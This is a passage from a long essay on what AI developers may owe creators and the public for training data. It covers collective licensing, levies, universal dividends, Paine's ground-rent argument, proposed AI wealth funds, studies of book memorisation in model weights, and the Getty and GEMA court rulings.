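Google once came close to paying copyright owners for the books it had scanned. It agreed to pay $60 per book and to give 63 per cent of later revenue to a registry for the owners, according to Samuelson's slides for the talk *Generative AI* (2025). The court rejected the settlement, but a registry that could handle millions of scanned books could presumably also handle the books in an AI company's library.

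Supporters of collective licensing have a reasonable answer about costs, at least for professional work. The British body that collects for publishers keeps only a little over 5 per cent of the money it handles, according to Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies*. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, call such organisations "uniquely equipped" to earn money for creators and publishers. Costs look like a bigger problem for people nobody has on file. ASCAP, which collects for American songwriters, has a minimum payment of $100 by cheque and $1 by bank transfer. Under those rules, the novelist's $130 would be paid out, but the nurse's 80 cents would stay with the society.

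ASCAP also knows which songs people played. Sag thinks a similar society for AI would lack such records, so it could only divide the money equally among everyone who had ever posted anything, and would end up paying only the big companies. That is too pessimistic, because the society could use other rough guides. The US Copyright Office has suggested using a work's revenue as a proxy for its value, as Stephens mentions in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI*. A bestseller would then earn more than a forgotten thriller, even though the thriller may have contributed just as much to the model, and a free blog would earn nothing.

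Some countries allow extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society can license works by people who never joined it. This could cover works by dead authors whose heirs nobody can find. Stephens reports that Spain proposed such a scheme for AI and withdrew it after rightsholders objected.

### A new right or a levy

The learnright that Shoemaker's argument counts against would be a seventh exclusive right in American copyright law. *Copyright Law Wasn’t Built for the AI Era. We Need ‘Learnright.’* (Malone and Pasquale, 2026) explains how it might work. Creators would choose a broker to sell their training rights or join a clearinghouse modelled on ASCAP, and supply and demand would set the price. Auditors would check each model's training data without trying to trace its outputs. Employees who reported unlicensed training would receive rewards.

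This avoids the tracing problem, and a broker with ten thousand novels can bargain in a way that a single novelist can't. But the right would belong to whoever holds the copyright, so a journalist who had signed over all their copyrights would gain nothing. Creators would also have to opt in. Malone and Pasquale count that as an advantage, since it keeps out material whose makers didn't think it worth registering. But the nurse may value her post highly and not know that she could register it. A new right would also normally govern only future training, so it would do nothing about the models that already exist.

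A levy on AI companies, like the one Pasquale and Sun proposed, could reach those models. A public body or a society would collect the money and pay it to creators. In November 2026 the think tank Open Future published its own version, *Sharing the Value of AI training*, arguing that even a well-functioning licensing market can't cover most of the content in training data. Even Mistral, a French AI developer, has called for a European levy. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) proposes charging for large training runs and for heavy use of models in Britain, and having an independent trust distribute the proceeds "without requiring perfect attribution".

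Levies have a mixed history. When digital tape recorders reached American shops, Congress put a levy on the machines and blank tapes to pay copyright owners. Samuelson notes that the computer industry had persuaded Congress to leave out hard drives, and people soon copied their music onto those instead. Developers might likewise avoid a levy on training by training abroad, which is a reason to charge for the use of models as well.

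It matters just as much who receives the money. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won’t Make Anything “Fair”*, predicts tiny sums that go mostly to intermediaries. He recalls a European law that gave news publishers a new right over their articles online and told governments to secure a share for journalists, which few of them bothered to do. A levy could avoid this by paying writers directly, whoever owns their copyright. That would make it the only one of the four schemes to pay a journalist whose contract promises her nothing. (Whether payment would also speed up the replacement of creators, as *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) warns, is a separate question.)

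### Owing a sum that nobody can calculate

Developers sometimes treat these difficulties as a reason to pay nothing. Samuelson doubts that collective licensing can work, but she doesn't find this argument persuasive. She imagines a company saying that it would have had to pay for copying a few works but should pay nothing because it copied billions.

Uncertainty about a sum doesn't normally cancel a debt. If you put your elbow through a stranger's unsold painting, you owe the painter something, even though nobody can say what it would have sold for. Six friends at a restaurant who can't remember who ordered what still split the bill, even though the one who had only soup pays more than their share.

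The friends could in principle have kept a list, but better records would resolve only part of the uncertainty about training. Even if we could trace exactly how *The Lost Night* moved every weight in a model, we would still have to choose between paying for influence, for length, for sales or for lost income. So there may be no exact sum that the developer owes Bartz, only a range of defensible ones, none of which has to be zero. A developer that picks subtraction because it gives zero is letting its own interest decide what it owes.

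The cost of paying contributors doesn't usually reduce the debt, because whoever owes money is normally expected to cover the cost of delivering it. Developers also created some of the difficulty themselves. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) points out that paying for scraped text would require much better records of authorship and a way to direct money to a particular person. Much of the web never had such records, which isn't the developers' fault. But software that cleans web pages sometimes removes the author's name, and developers who discard that information can't complain that authorship is hard to reconstruct.

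Even so, spending $5 to deliver 80 cents to the nurse would be silly, and she would probably agree. A developer can pay a roughly fair flat sum, as the friends do with the bill, to authors it can find, such as anyone with a publisher and a book in the shops. For people it can't find, or whose shares are too small to send, it has to meet the debt in some other way rather than keep the money. If half of the $10 billion belonged to people with shares of less than a dollar, a developer excused by the cost of sending it would gain $5 billion by taking a little from each of many people.

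Some of what is owed might not be money. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which creative workers gave up some payment in return for credit. Credit is easy to give when a source can be traced, but it would mean little to the nurse, who might not want her name attached to a stranger's condolence letter.

If a developer can't deliver payments to individual contributors, the obvious alternative is to put the money into a shared fund. But a fund for professional novelists wouldn't repay the nurse, just as paying one neighbour wouldn't settle a debt to another. If her 80 cents can't go to her, it should go to something she shares with the football fan and everyone else who wrote on the web.

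## Is the debt owed to everyone instead of to particular people?

Some people think that AI developers should pay everyone, and not just because it would be impractical to send individual contributors sums as small as 80 cents. Their view, universal restitution, is that developers owe the public, or the whole human race, for what went into their models. If they are right, the writer Andrea Bartz may have no more claim on Anthropic than anyone else has.

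But who counts as "everyone" depends on the reason for paying. Suppose the nurse has a newborn grandson. He has never written a word, so no developer can owe him for his work. He might still have a claim to a share of something much older, such as the English language, and he may grow up to find that AI has taken the job he wanted. Campaigners for universal payment often mix these reasons, although they justify paying different groups of people.

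### Who is on the list?

The simplest reason for paying everyone is that nearly everyone helped. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* says "AI wouldn't exist without you", since anyone who has posted a comment on Reddit or a rant on Facebook plays a tiny part in the models. Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, also counts "every email that you send out", as Fortune (2026) reported. But scraping copies open web pages, not private inboxes, so someone who has only written private emails probably contributed nothing. The argument from contribution covers a huge number of people in every country with an internet connection, but it doesn't cover people who have put nothing on the open web, such as babies.

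Even if nobody can tell whose words did what, that isn't enough reason to share the proceeds from the training data equally, though other people argue that it is. Suppose three farmers pour their wheat into the same silo, and nobody can say afterwards which grain is whose. If one farmer brought ten lorry-loads and the others brought one each, it would be unfair to split the money three ways, and a neighbour who brought no wheat should get none of the money. Mixing gives only the contributors a joint claim, and equal shares are reasonable only when nobody knows how much each of them brought.

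The baby has a stronger claim if the real input was something nobody alive made. Every novel, blog post and forum thread in the training data depends on grammar, arithmetic, stories and discoveries from earlier generations, and the baby inherits these as much as Bartz does.

Finally, AI may harm everyone. Sanders told reporters that it would affect every man, woman and child in the country, and pointed to predictions about jobs, privacy and children's mental health. Such harm is a reason for payment, but it has little to do with training data. If a company put half the country's bookkeepers out of work, it would owe them the same amount whether it had licensed all its training text or scraped it without a license.

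| Reason for payment | The nurse's newborn grandson | A novelist in Lagos whose book a developer used | A bookkeeper in Ohio who never posted anything and lost her job to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone contributed | Gets nothing | Gets a share | Gets nothing |
| Nobody can separate the contributions | Gets nothing | Gets an estimated share | Gets nothing |
| The input was a common inheritance | Gets a share | Gets a share | Gets a share |
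| AI harms everyone | Gets something if it harms him | Gets something if it harms her | Gets something for her loss |

Only the argument from inheritance justifies paying all three of them whatever happens, so any scheme to pay literally everyone has to rely mostly on that argument.

### A tenth of a cent a word

In *The AI Dividend*, computer scientist Barath Raghavan and security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) proposed a universal payment funded by a fee on everything that generative AI produces in the United States. American organisations would pay the fee only if their annual revenue exceeded $10 million, which would exempt hobbyists and small firms. Foreign companies of any size would pay, so that nobody could avoid the fee by moving abroad. The Commerce Department would collect the money monthly and distribute it quarterly in equal shares, keeping no more than 1 per cent for its own costs.

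Schneier and Raghavan's essay of the same name proposed a starting rate of a tenth of a cent per word of AI output and predicted that each person would receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. They modeled it on the yearly dividend that Alaska has paid its residents from oil money for decades. To raise $200 per resident at that rate, AI systems would have to write 200,000 words a year for every resident, about the length of two novels.

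A reader of Schneier's blog noticed that OpenAI was then charging $0.002 for about 750 words from one of its cheaper models. The fee on those words would have been 75 cents, or 375 times the price. Raghavan and Schneier reply to such worries that even a fee of 100 times the cost would leave most uses affordable. That is plausible for a wedding speech, but less so for a model that writes 10,000 words of working before a one-line answer, since the fee would be $10 if it covered the working. The rate would probably have to fall, but the policy text provides only for raising it.

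Raghavan and Schneier give three reasons for paying everyone equally. They say that models need variety, which makes everyone valuable, including people who write rarely or badly. They also think it impossible to determine whose work matters most to a given model. And if the government paid people by the word, they would produce "endless drivel" to collect the money. This last concern applies only to future writing, since people can't change how much they wrote in the past. Raghavan and Schneier say that Congress and regulators should deal with harms separately.

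These are reasons to pay contributors, but the essay promises money to every American resident, including babies, while the policy text limits it to adults. The exemption is also odd, because a model avoids the fee only if its developer used only private data whose creators had explicitly agreed to AI use when they made it. Read literally, the developer of a model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* and other novels out of copyright would still have to pay. The developer can't owe that money to Jane Austen, and could owe it to the public only if the public has a claim on what dead authors left behind.

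### Rent for the earth

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, made a similar claim about land in *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96. He calls the earth before anyone farmed it "the common property of the human race". Farmers then made the land far more valuable, and Paine thinks they deserve to own what they added. But no one can separate the improvement from the land, so the people who owned the improvement came to own the land as well, and everyone else lost their share. Paine concludes that each landowner owes the community a "ground-rent" for the land but should keep the value of the cultivation.

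Paine wanted to put the rent into a national fund that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. He insisted that this was "a right, and not a charity", because the landowners would be returning something that had never been theirs.

Two centuries later, the political economist Gar Alperovitz and the policy researcher Lew Daly applied the argument to knowledge instead of land in *Unjust Deserts* (2008). They point out that someone who works as long and as hard as a worker of 1870 now produces perhaps fifteen times as much. Most of the difference comes from science, technology and skills that earlier people developed and handed on, not from greater intelligence or diligence, and nobody living did anything to deserve that inheritance. Alperovitz and Daly conclude that the rich have earned much less of their wealth than they suppose, and that society may claim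 a good deal of it back.

Generative AI seems to fit this argument well. A developer combines language and knowledge it didn't create with the work of its engineers, and nobody can separate the two in the resulting weights. Like Paine's farmer, the developer then owns all of it.

The comparison fails because training a model doesn't take the language away from anyone. Paine describes his payments as compensation for a lost inheritance, because a man with no land can't plant beans in a field that somebody else has fenced. But when Anthropic trains a model on English prose, the nurse's grandson can still learn English, and he can use the chatbot too. If nobody owns the language and nobody loses it, a developer could say that it owes people no more for using the language than sailors owe them for using the wind.

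A defender of universal restitution can answer that shared knowledge has to be maintained. If people stop answering each other's questions on open forums and ask a private chatbot instead, the answers never become shared knowledge, and the baby inherits less than he otherwise would. That would be a real loss, close to the one Paine described. But the debt would grow or shrink with the damage to the forums, rather than arise from training itself.

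The other problem is that if inherited knowledge creates a debt, nearly everybody owes it. A baker uses knowledge of yeast that is thousands of years old, a drug company depends on the periodic table, and an accountant uses Arabic numerals.

Paine held that whatever property people accumulate beyond what their own labour produces comes from living in society. If so, everyone with a fortune owes society a debt, as Alperovitz and Daly would agree, and an obvious way to collect it is through ordinary taxes on profits, incomes and estates. This is a respectable position, but it gives no reason to single out OpenAI. A very profitable AI company should pay a lot of tax because of its profits, as should any other very profitable company.

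One could argue that AI companies owe more than others do, because a language model consists almost entirely of inherited language, but it is hard to turn that into a rate. Paine thought that cultivation had made land worth ten times as much, which would leave about a tenth of the value for the earth itself, and he could at least compare a ploughed field with a wild one. Nobody can make a similar comparison for a chatbot, because the model would be worth nothing if either the language or the engineers' work were taken away.

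The argument from inheritance implies a debt to everyone, but it supports fair taxation better than a special debt for training. Unlike the baker, AI developers also took recent work from hundreds of millions of living people, so the argument from contribution applies again, and it implies a debt to fewer people.

### Half the stock

Since 2025, proposals to pay everyone have moved from essays into legislation, and they now usually call for a public stake in the companies. In June 2026 Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. It would require every company whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year to hand over new shares until the public owned half of the company. A seven-member commission would hold the shares, vote them and appoint directors. A sovereign wealth fund is normally a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenue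 (Schena 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*), but this one would start with no surplus. Each year Congress could spend 5 per cent of the fund's value on payments to Americans and on things like health care and housing.

Sanders bases the bill on training data. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he says that the work of millions of people has "essentially been stolen", and that AI rests on a public resource "far more valuable than oil". These are different complaints. If the work was stolen, the debt is owed to the writers and artists who made it, but if it was a public resource, it wasn't stolen from them in particular. The bill's findings make both complaints, but its payments fit only the second, because a novelist would receive the same amount as the Anthropic co-founder who downloaded Books3.

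The bill adopts a tax designed by two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who make both the argument from harm and the argument from contribution. Their *Sharing the Algorithm* lists four harms of AI that public ownership would address, beginning with the unauthorised use of millions of copyrighted works. Their *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* calls the tax partly a matter of corrective justice, since companies used the public's labour and data and the models would be worthless without them.

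The companies' own proposals sound similar but have a different justification. In April 2026, OpenAI called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a way to share prosperity. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* bases the case for the fund on the falling value of labour, because when machines do the work, wealth goes to those who "own the robots". The Decoder reports that the fund would invest in the wider economy as well as in AI companies.

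Anthropic's reason for considering payments to the public is unemployment. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei, suggests long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic's policy framework of the same name also reserves basic income and wealth funds for unprecedented unemployment. The Sanders bill names Anthropic among the industry's supporters of a fund, but Anthropic had included the idea in a list of responses to dramatic job losses and warned that the list didn't necessarily represent its position.

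Politicians have added further reasons. Donald Trump wants the government to hold stakes in the industry so that Americans can share in its success, which he says "would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026). In South Korea, where AI has driven up the value of two chipmakers, a presidential aide suggested a "citizen dividend" from the extra profits, according to Bao Yilong of the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund that would help build the machines and share the wealth from them, which would make the public an investor.

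The reason for paying people determines when the money is due. Compensation for unemployment is due only if people lose their jobs, and a share in AI's success is due only if it succeeds. But if developers owe people for training data, they have owed it since they trained their models. A company can therefore support a generous fund for the 2030s on either of the first two grounds without admitting that it owes anyone anything now. Such a fund would treat as charity what Paine considered a right.

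Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies might each give the government 5 per cent of their stock, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz make a related complaint about this voluntary version. They expect the government to receive non-voting shares in exchange for undisclosed favours, and they note that this administration or the next could undo the deal.

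Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also criticizes the comparison with oil and thinks the Norwegian and Alaskan model fits AI companies poorly. The objection has some merit. Norway and Alaska had rights over the oil before any company drilled for it, and oil, unlike knowledge, is gone once a company sells it. Sanders needs to show that the public has a right over its accumulated knowledge, and calling that knowledge a resource doesn't establish such a right.

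### Two dollars, or eight cents

How much would people get? Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which comes to $68 billion a year. One per cent of that is $680 million:

$680 million ÷ 340 million US residents = $2 each per year

$680 million ÷ 8.2 billion people worldwide = 8 cents each per year

If the Commerce Department paid the $2 in quarterly installments, Raghavan and Schneier's rules would let it spend only half a cent on delivering each 50 cents. The $680 million could do far more good as a single sum. The newsletter essay *AI, You owe us* proposes returning the gains from AI to the public systems that AI drew on. Libraries, archives and free encyclopedias would be good candidates, because they maintain the common stock of knowledge and the nurse, the football fan and the baby can all use them.

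Sanders promises much more. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office, values half of the companies at $7 trillion. Five per cent of that is $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American. The same money would give everyone in the world about $43. The sum is so much bigger because Sanders would take half of an industry, and it doesn't measure what anyone contributed.

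Equal shares also change who gains. If the developer divided its $10 billion payout equally among all 8.2 billion people, each would get $1.22. The nurse would get 42 cents more than if she were paid by length, and the novelist would get 99 per cent less than the $130 she was due.

Equal shares are a sensible rule for people in the nurse's position, because their contributions were small, nobody can rank them, and the differences come to pennies. The novelist's case is different because Anthropic chose books for the quality of their writing and had a catalogue with her name in it. Raghavan and Schneier are right that a model needs variety, but that doesn't mean every contributor should be paid the same.

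### The novelist in Lagos

The technologist Ben Werdmuller hated the AI Dividend. He objected that it would pay only Americans, though the companies had infringed other people's rights just as much. "On the internet, the public is global", he wrote. Several readers of Schneier's blog agreed, and one pointed out sarcastically that ChatGPT can answer questions in Dutch.

Raghavan and Schneier anticipated this complaint. They say that data from the United States is the most valuable for models used there, and that other countries can charge their own fees, much as European countries collect value added tax on what Europeans buy. This is practical, since no world government exists to run a global fund. But value added tax is collected where the customers are, while the debt is supposed to be owed to contributors. A Nigerian novelist's English is as useful to an American chatbot as an American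 novelist's. If few Nigerians can afford to use AI, a Nigerian fee will raise very little, however many Nigerian books the developers used.

The objection applies more strongly to Sanders, because his bill appeals to "humanity's collective intelligence" but pays only about 4 per cent of humanity. Jacobin's *AI Is a Product of Humanity. Humanity Should Own AI* stresses that the training data came from around the world, yet still calls his tax a reasonable compensatory measure. The tax would be reasonable as a first instalment. A national fund could set aside a fixed share for people abroad, perhaps for schools and libraries in poorer countries, where $43 a head buys a lot. A government that won't do that should call its payment a national tax and stop justifying it in humanity's name.

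### A creditor who can't sue

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion because three authors sued it. A debt owed to everyone would be harder to enforce, because humanity can't sue as a group. If a developer didn't pay, no particular person would have been cheated, and no one would have much reason to spend a year pursuing a share of, say, $2.

Universal payments have a mixed record on this point. Alaska's dividend has lasted for decades, but the cheque fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to figures in Sanders's bill. RadicalxChange, a group that proposes new forms of shared ownership, argues that a transfer lasts only as long as it is politically convenient, while a stake makes people part-owners and is harder to take away. The stake probably is harder to take away, but the income from it is less secure. Alaska owns its fund, and the cheque still shrank. Under the Sanders bill,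 too, the public would own the shares, but Congress would decide how much of the yearly 5 per cent to pay out and to whom.

The bill also has to pass first, and the Congressional Research Service warned in a report that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS (2026). Some opponents worry more about the government as an owner than about the companies. Paying a government is different from paying its people, and David Sacks, the venture capitalist who used to run AI policy at the White House, warned that state ownership would speed up the merging of government and corporate power.

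The debt to the public can be real even if no one can enforce it, just as polluters owed something to the people downwind long before anyone could make them pay. But the lack of enforcement gives developers a motive to prefer this debt to the others, and a company that acknowledges it may hope to put off paying anyone. Trump told an AI summit in Washington that companies can't be expected to pay for each work used to train a model. Axios observes that some AI leaders talk instead about spreading the wealth later, if AI creates trillions of dollars.

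### Could a free chatbot be the repayment?

Developers might say they already compensate everyone, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for free. Most of those people would surely rather give up $2 a year than the chatbot. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Altman, who used to favour a basic income, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed amount of money.

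However, companies have their own reasons for giving a product away, since free users may become subscribers. Raghavan and Schneier treat free access as a possible loss leader and would still charge the fee on it. A debtor also can't normally choose to pay in its own goods or services. If your neighbour earned £300 with your van, you could still ask for the money even if they offered you free lifts to the station. A bakery must also pay its miller even if its customers get excellent bread at a low price.

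Cheap bread counts for more when nobody in particular supplied the input than when there is a particular creditor, like the miller. Public access to a model is therefore a poor way to repay Bartz but a fairly good answer to Paine. His landowners owed rent because they had fenced the land, so a farmer who let everyone walk in and pick the beans would hardly owe the public anything more. A developer that publishes its weights comes close to this, because anyone may study, change and build on what it made from the common stock.

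Even so, some people would get much less than others. A large model needs expensive chips, so a university can run published weights but the nurse probably can't. Someone without internet access gets nothing from the weights or the free chatbot. A developer may also have good reasons to keep its weights private, such as fear of what criminals would do with them. In that case it can pay money instead, and a cheap subscription will cover only part of what it owes.

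One reader of Schneier's blog suggested forcing companies to publish the data they extracted. That would return the material to the public more directly than any chatbot does. But it would also make *The Lost Night* free to read online, so the companies would be repaying the public with Bartz's property.

### Sand and bricks

Suppose a builder takes sand from a public beach and bricks from your yard. The council bills the builder for the sand, and the builder pays. The builder still owes you for the bricks, even if the council spends the money on a park you enjoy.

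Universal claims likewise exist alongside particular ones. An author whose book a developer selected has her own claim, whatever the public is also owed. Hers should come first because she contributed more and the developer knows where to find her. The nurse also has a claim, and a common fund is the best way to meet it. The baby did no work and so has no claim for it, but he has an interest in inheriting a rich stock of knowledge and living under fair taxes. AI companies and everyone else who prospers share the duty to provide both.

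Debts to particular people can overlap with what a developer owes the fund. A developer that has paid Bartz a proper fee for her book shouldn't also pay into the fund for it, so it could subtract what it has paid to individuals from what it owes for contributions as a whole. But it shouldn't subtract its payments to the fund from what it owes individuals. The AI Dividend comes close to allowing that, because companies that agree to pay into the fund receive a compulsory licence to train on public data. Raghavan and Schneier leave copyright claims to the courts, so a novelist could still sue. But an illustrator who posts her work on an open website might find that companies had gained the right to use all of it in return for a couple of hundred dollars a year, the same sum her neighbours get.

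RadicalxChange proposes that the public own part of AI and that creators also receive a share, which would give them a reason to keep publishing instead of restricting access to their work. Doing both is better than doing either alone. It costs developers more, as it should if they took both what belongs to everyone and the work of particular people.

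## Does the wrong continue once the model exists?

Suppose Anthropic wronged Andrea Bartz by training a model on *The Lost Night*. Nobody at the company has needed her novel since the training ended, but the company still has the weights, and customers still pay to use them. Did Anthropic wrong her only once, when it trained the model, or is it still wronging her now?

One view is that the wrong ended with the training but left a debt, so a developer that pays the debt may keep its model. Another is that the weights still contain the books, so keeping the model is like keeping a pirated copy, and the wrong continues until the developer removes the books or gets permission. A third is that a developer commits a new wrong every day it profits from the model without paying the people whose work went into it.

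Payment could settle Bartz's complaint if it is about an unpaid debt, but if she objects to Anthropic still having her novel, payment isn't enough unless she agrees to sell. Whether the weights contain her novel is partly a question of fact, and researchers have found ways to test it.

### Looking for a novel in a file of numbers

Researchers can't search a model's weights for Bartz's first sentence, so they give the model part of a book and check whether it continues word for word, which they call extraction. A long enough match is strong evidence of memorisation, because the model has no other source for the text.

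Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They took 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Then they moved ten characters along and did it again, about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby*. The probability for each passage is the product of 50 others:

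P(passage) = P(token 51) × P(token 52) × … × P(token 100)

Each factor is the chance of the right token given everything before it. The product is usually very small. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce the passage only about once in 200 tries. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if its probability was at least one in a thousand.

To check that they weren't just measuring good guesswork, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had collected the training data for its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these novels, the most likely passage had about a one in ten quadrillion chance of being reproduced.

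Books that Meta did train on gave very different results, even within a single model, Llama 3.1 70B:

| Book | Share of the text in memorised passages |
|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.3% |
| *The Alchemist* | 49.1% |
| *Beloved* | 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |

Most of the 200 books were much closer to *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. At the other extreme, when Cooper and colleagues prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced nearly all 304 pages of *Harry Potter*. *1984* was almost as thoroughly memorised. Such books can sometimes be extracted even when a model's weights are private. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting both almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

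Popular books are probably easier to memorise because pieces of them appear all over the web. But developers' choices matter too. Two models of about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, had memorised only about 4 and 6 per cent of *The Alchemist*. Removing duplicates from the training data is one known way to reduce memorisation, so developers bear some responsibility for it.

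### Two cups on the table

Some published figures are much higher. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) concludes that leading models store copyrighted books in their weights, and reports that further training can make them reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the method behind this figure is invalid.

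The method counts any run of five words that also appears somewhere in the book. In Cooper's made-up example, a model writes that Oscar "set two cups on the table", and the novel also contains "two cups on the table", which could easily be a coincidence. Researchers usually require a match of about 37 words. The model also had a hundred attempts at each excerpt, and its instructions included a detailed plot summary, which could supply the names and phrases it was supposed to remember. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reported coverage of 20 to 51 per cent, although no single attempt had matched its excerpt for more than 20 words.

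Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, are real, but objects to adding up fragments and calling the total a book. Putting the fragments in order would require a copy of the book, and buying a copy is cheaper than reconstructing one from fragments. Cooper went public with the objection because people involved in or planning lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, show how easily such tests go wrong. Using another team's method, they got an older Llama model to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The same method produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. So producing the Gretzky line this way didn't show that the model had memorised it.

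Tests can also miss much of what a model has memorised. The 2025 study counted only exact matches, so a passage with one changed comma would not count. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) allowed small differences in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, and the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from one model rose from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent. A model may also have memorised a passage that nobody will ever extract. If text from outside the training data has a probability of one in 10³⁰, a passage with a probability of one in 10²⁰ stands out as memorised, but no user could make enough attempts to see it.

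If nobody can extract a copy from the model, keeping that copy does the author no further harm, though the developer may have done wrong in making it. *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B is different, because anyone with suitable hardware can get the model to reproduce it.

So some models still contain a few famous books, but for most other books this is false, or at least unproven. Nobody has published such a test of *The Lost Night* on Claude, whose weights Anthropic keeps private. As a successful thriller that isn't world-famous, it probably has more in common with *Sandman Slim* than with *Harry Potter*. If the wrong continues only where a model has memorised a book, Meta is still wronging J. K. Rowling but has stopped wronging most of the other authors in Books3, although it treated their books in the same way.

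### London and Munich

In November 2025, two courts considered whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. They reached opposite conclusions within days of each other, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

In the London case, which was about pictures, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training itself because it had no evidence that any of it took place in Britain, according to Tobitt (2025). It still argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), even though engineers had copied pictures to train the model. She said that the weights were purely the product of patterns and features learned in training, and that they "have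 never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025).

A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled on song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce their lyrics. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025) and considered the details of how memorisation works irrelevant. It held that the European exception for data mining covers making a training dataset but not memorisation in the model (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*).

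The same Munich court went further in July 2026, when GEMA won a case against the music generator Suno over songs including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or an MP3. These files contain numbers that don't resemble a picture or a tune, and they lose some detail, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of it.

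The JPEG comparison fits works that can be recovered from a model. Whether a file contains a song should depend on whether someone can recover the song from it, not on what the numbers look like. The comparison doesn't fit *Sandman Slim*, because less than half a per cent of the book was recovered, and a picture file that returned so little of the picture would be broken. The London judge's account fits most training data, but it is too strong as a general statement about models, and may be too strong even for Stable Diffusion. In the 2023 work that recovered small pictures from image models, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues also extracted close copies of about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion.

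Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court mistook incidental memorisation for copying. OpenAI presumably didn't set out to store anyone's lyrics. That affects how much we should blame the company, but not whether it has a copy of them. If you photograph a friend's new desk and accidentally capture a legible page of her diary, you have still copied the page, and you shouldn't post the picture once she has pointed it out.

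Both November rulings have gone to appeal. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty now argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing an actual copy. On this argument, a model could be an infringing copy because of how it was made, even if it had memorised nothing.

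Even if Getty wins, the ruling might cover only some models. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights of the downloadable version enter Britain, while those of the web version stay on servers abroad. The Munich order likewise forbids OpenAI to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Courts have to draw these territorial lines, but a songwriter's moral complaint is the same wherever the server is.

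Downloads make one moral difference, which is that Meta can stop offering a model but can't recall the copies users already have. Users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from a single website 105,029 times in May 2025 alone, and every complete copy of the weights contained most of *Harry Potter*.

### Wine from another man's grapes

Goetze compares a model to a cake made with stolen grain, which suggests a reply on behalf of the other authors. Nobody can get the grain back out of the cake, but it is still there. Perhaps *The Lost Night* is in Claude in the same way, even if Claude can't recite a line of it.

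Roman lawyers argued about such cases under the name *specificatio*, the making of a new thing from someone else's material. Suppose a man presses your grapes into wine without asking. The followers of the jurist Proculus said the wine was his because he had made a new thing. The rival school, named after Sabinus, said it was yours because the grapes were. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's lawyers settled on a compromise. The new thing belonged to the owner of the material if it could be turned back into that material, as a silver cup can be melted down. Otherwise, as with wine, it belonged to the maker.

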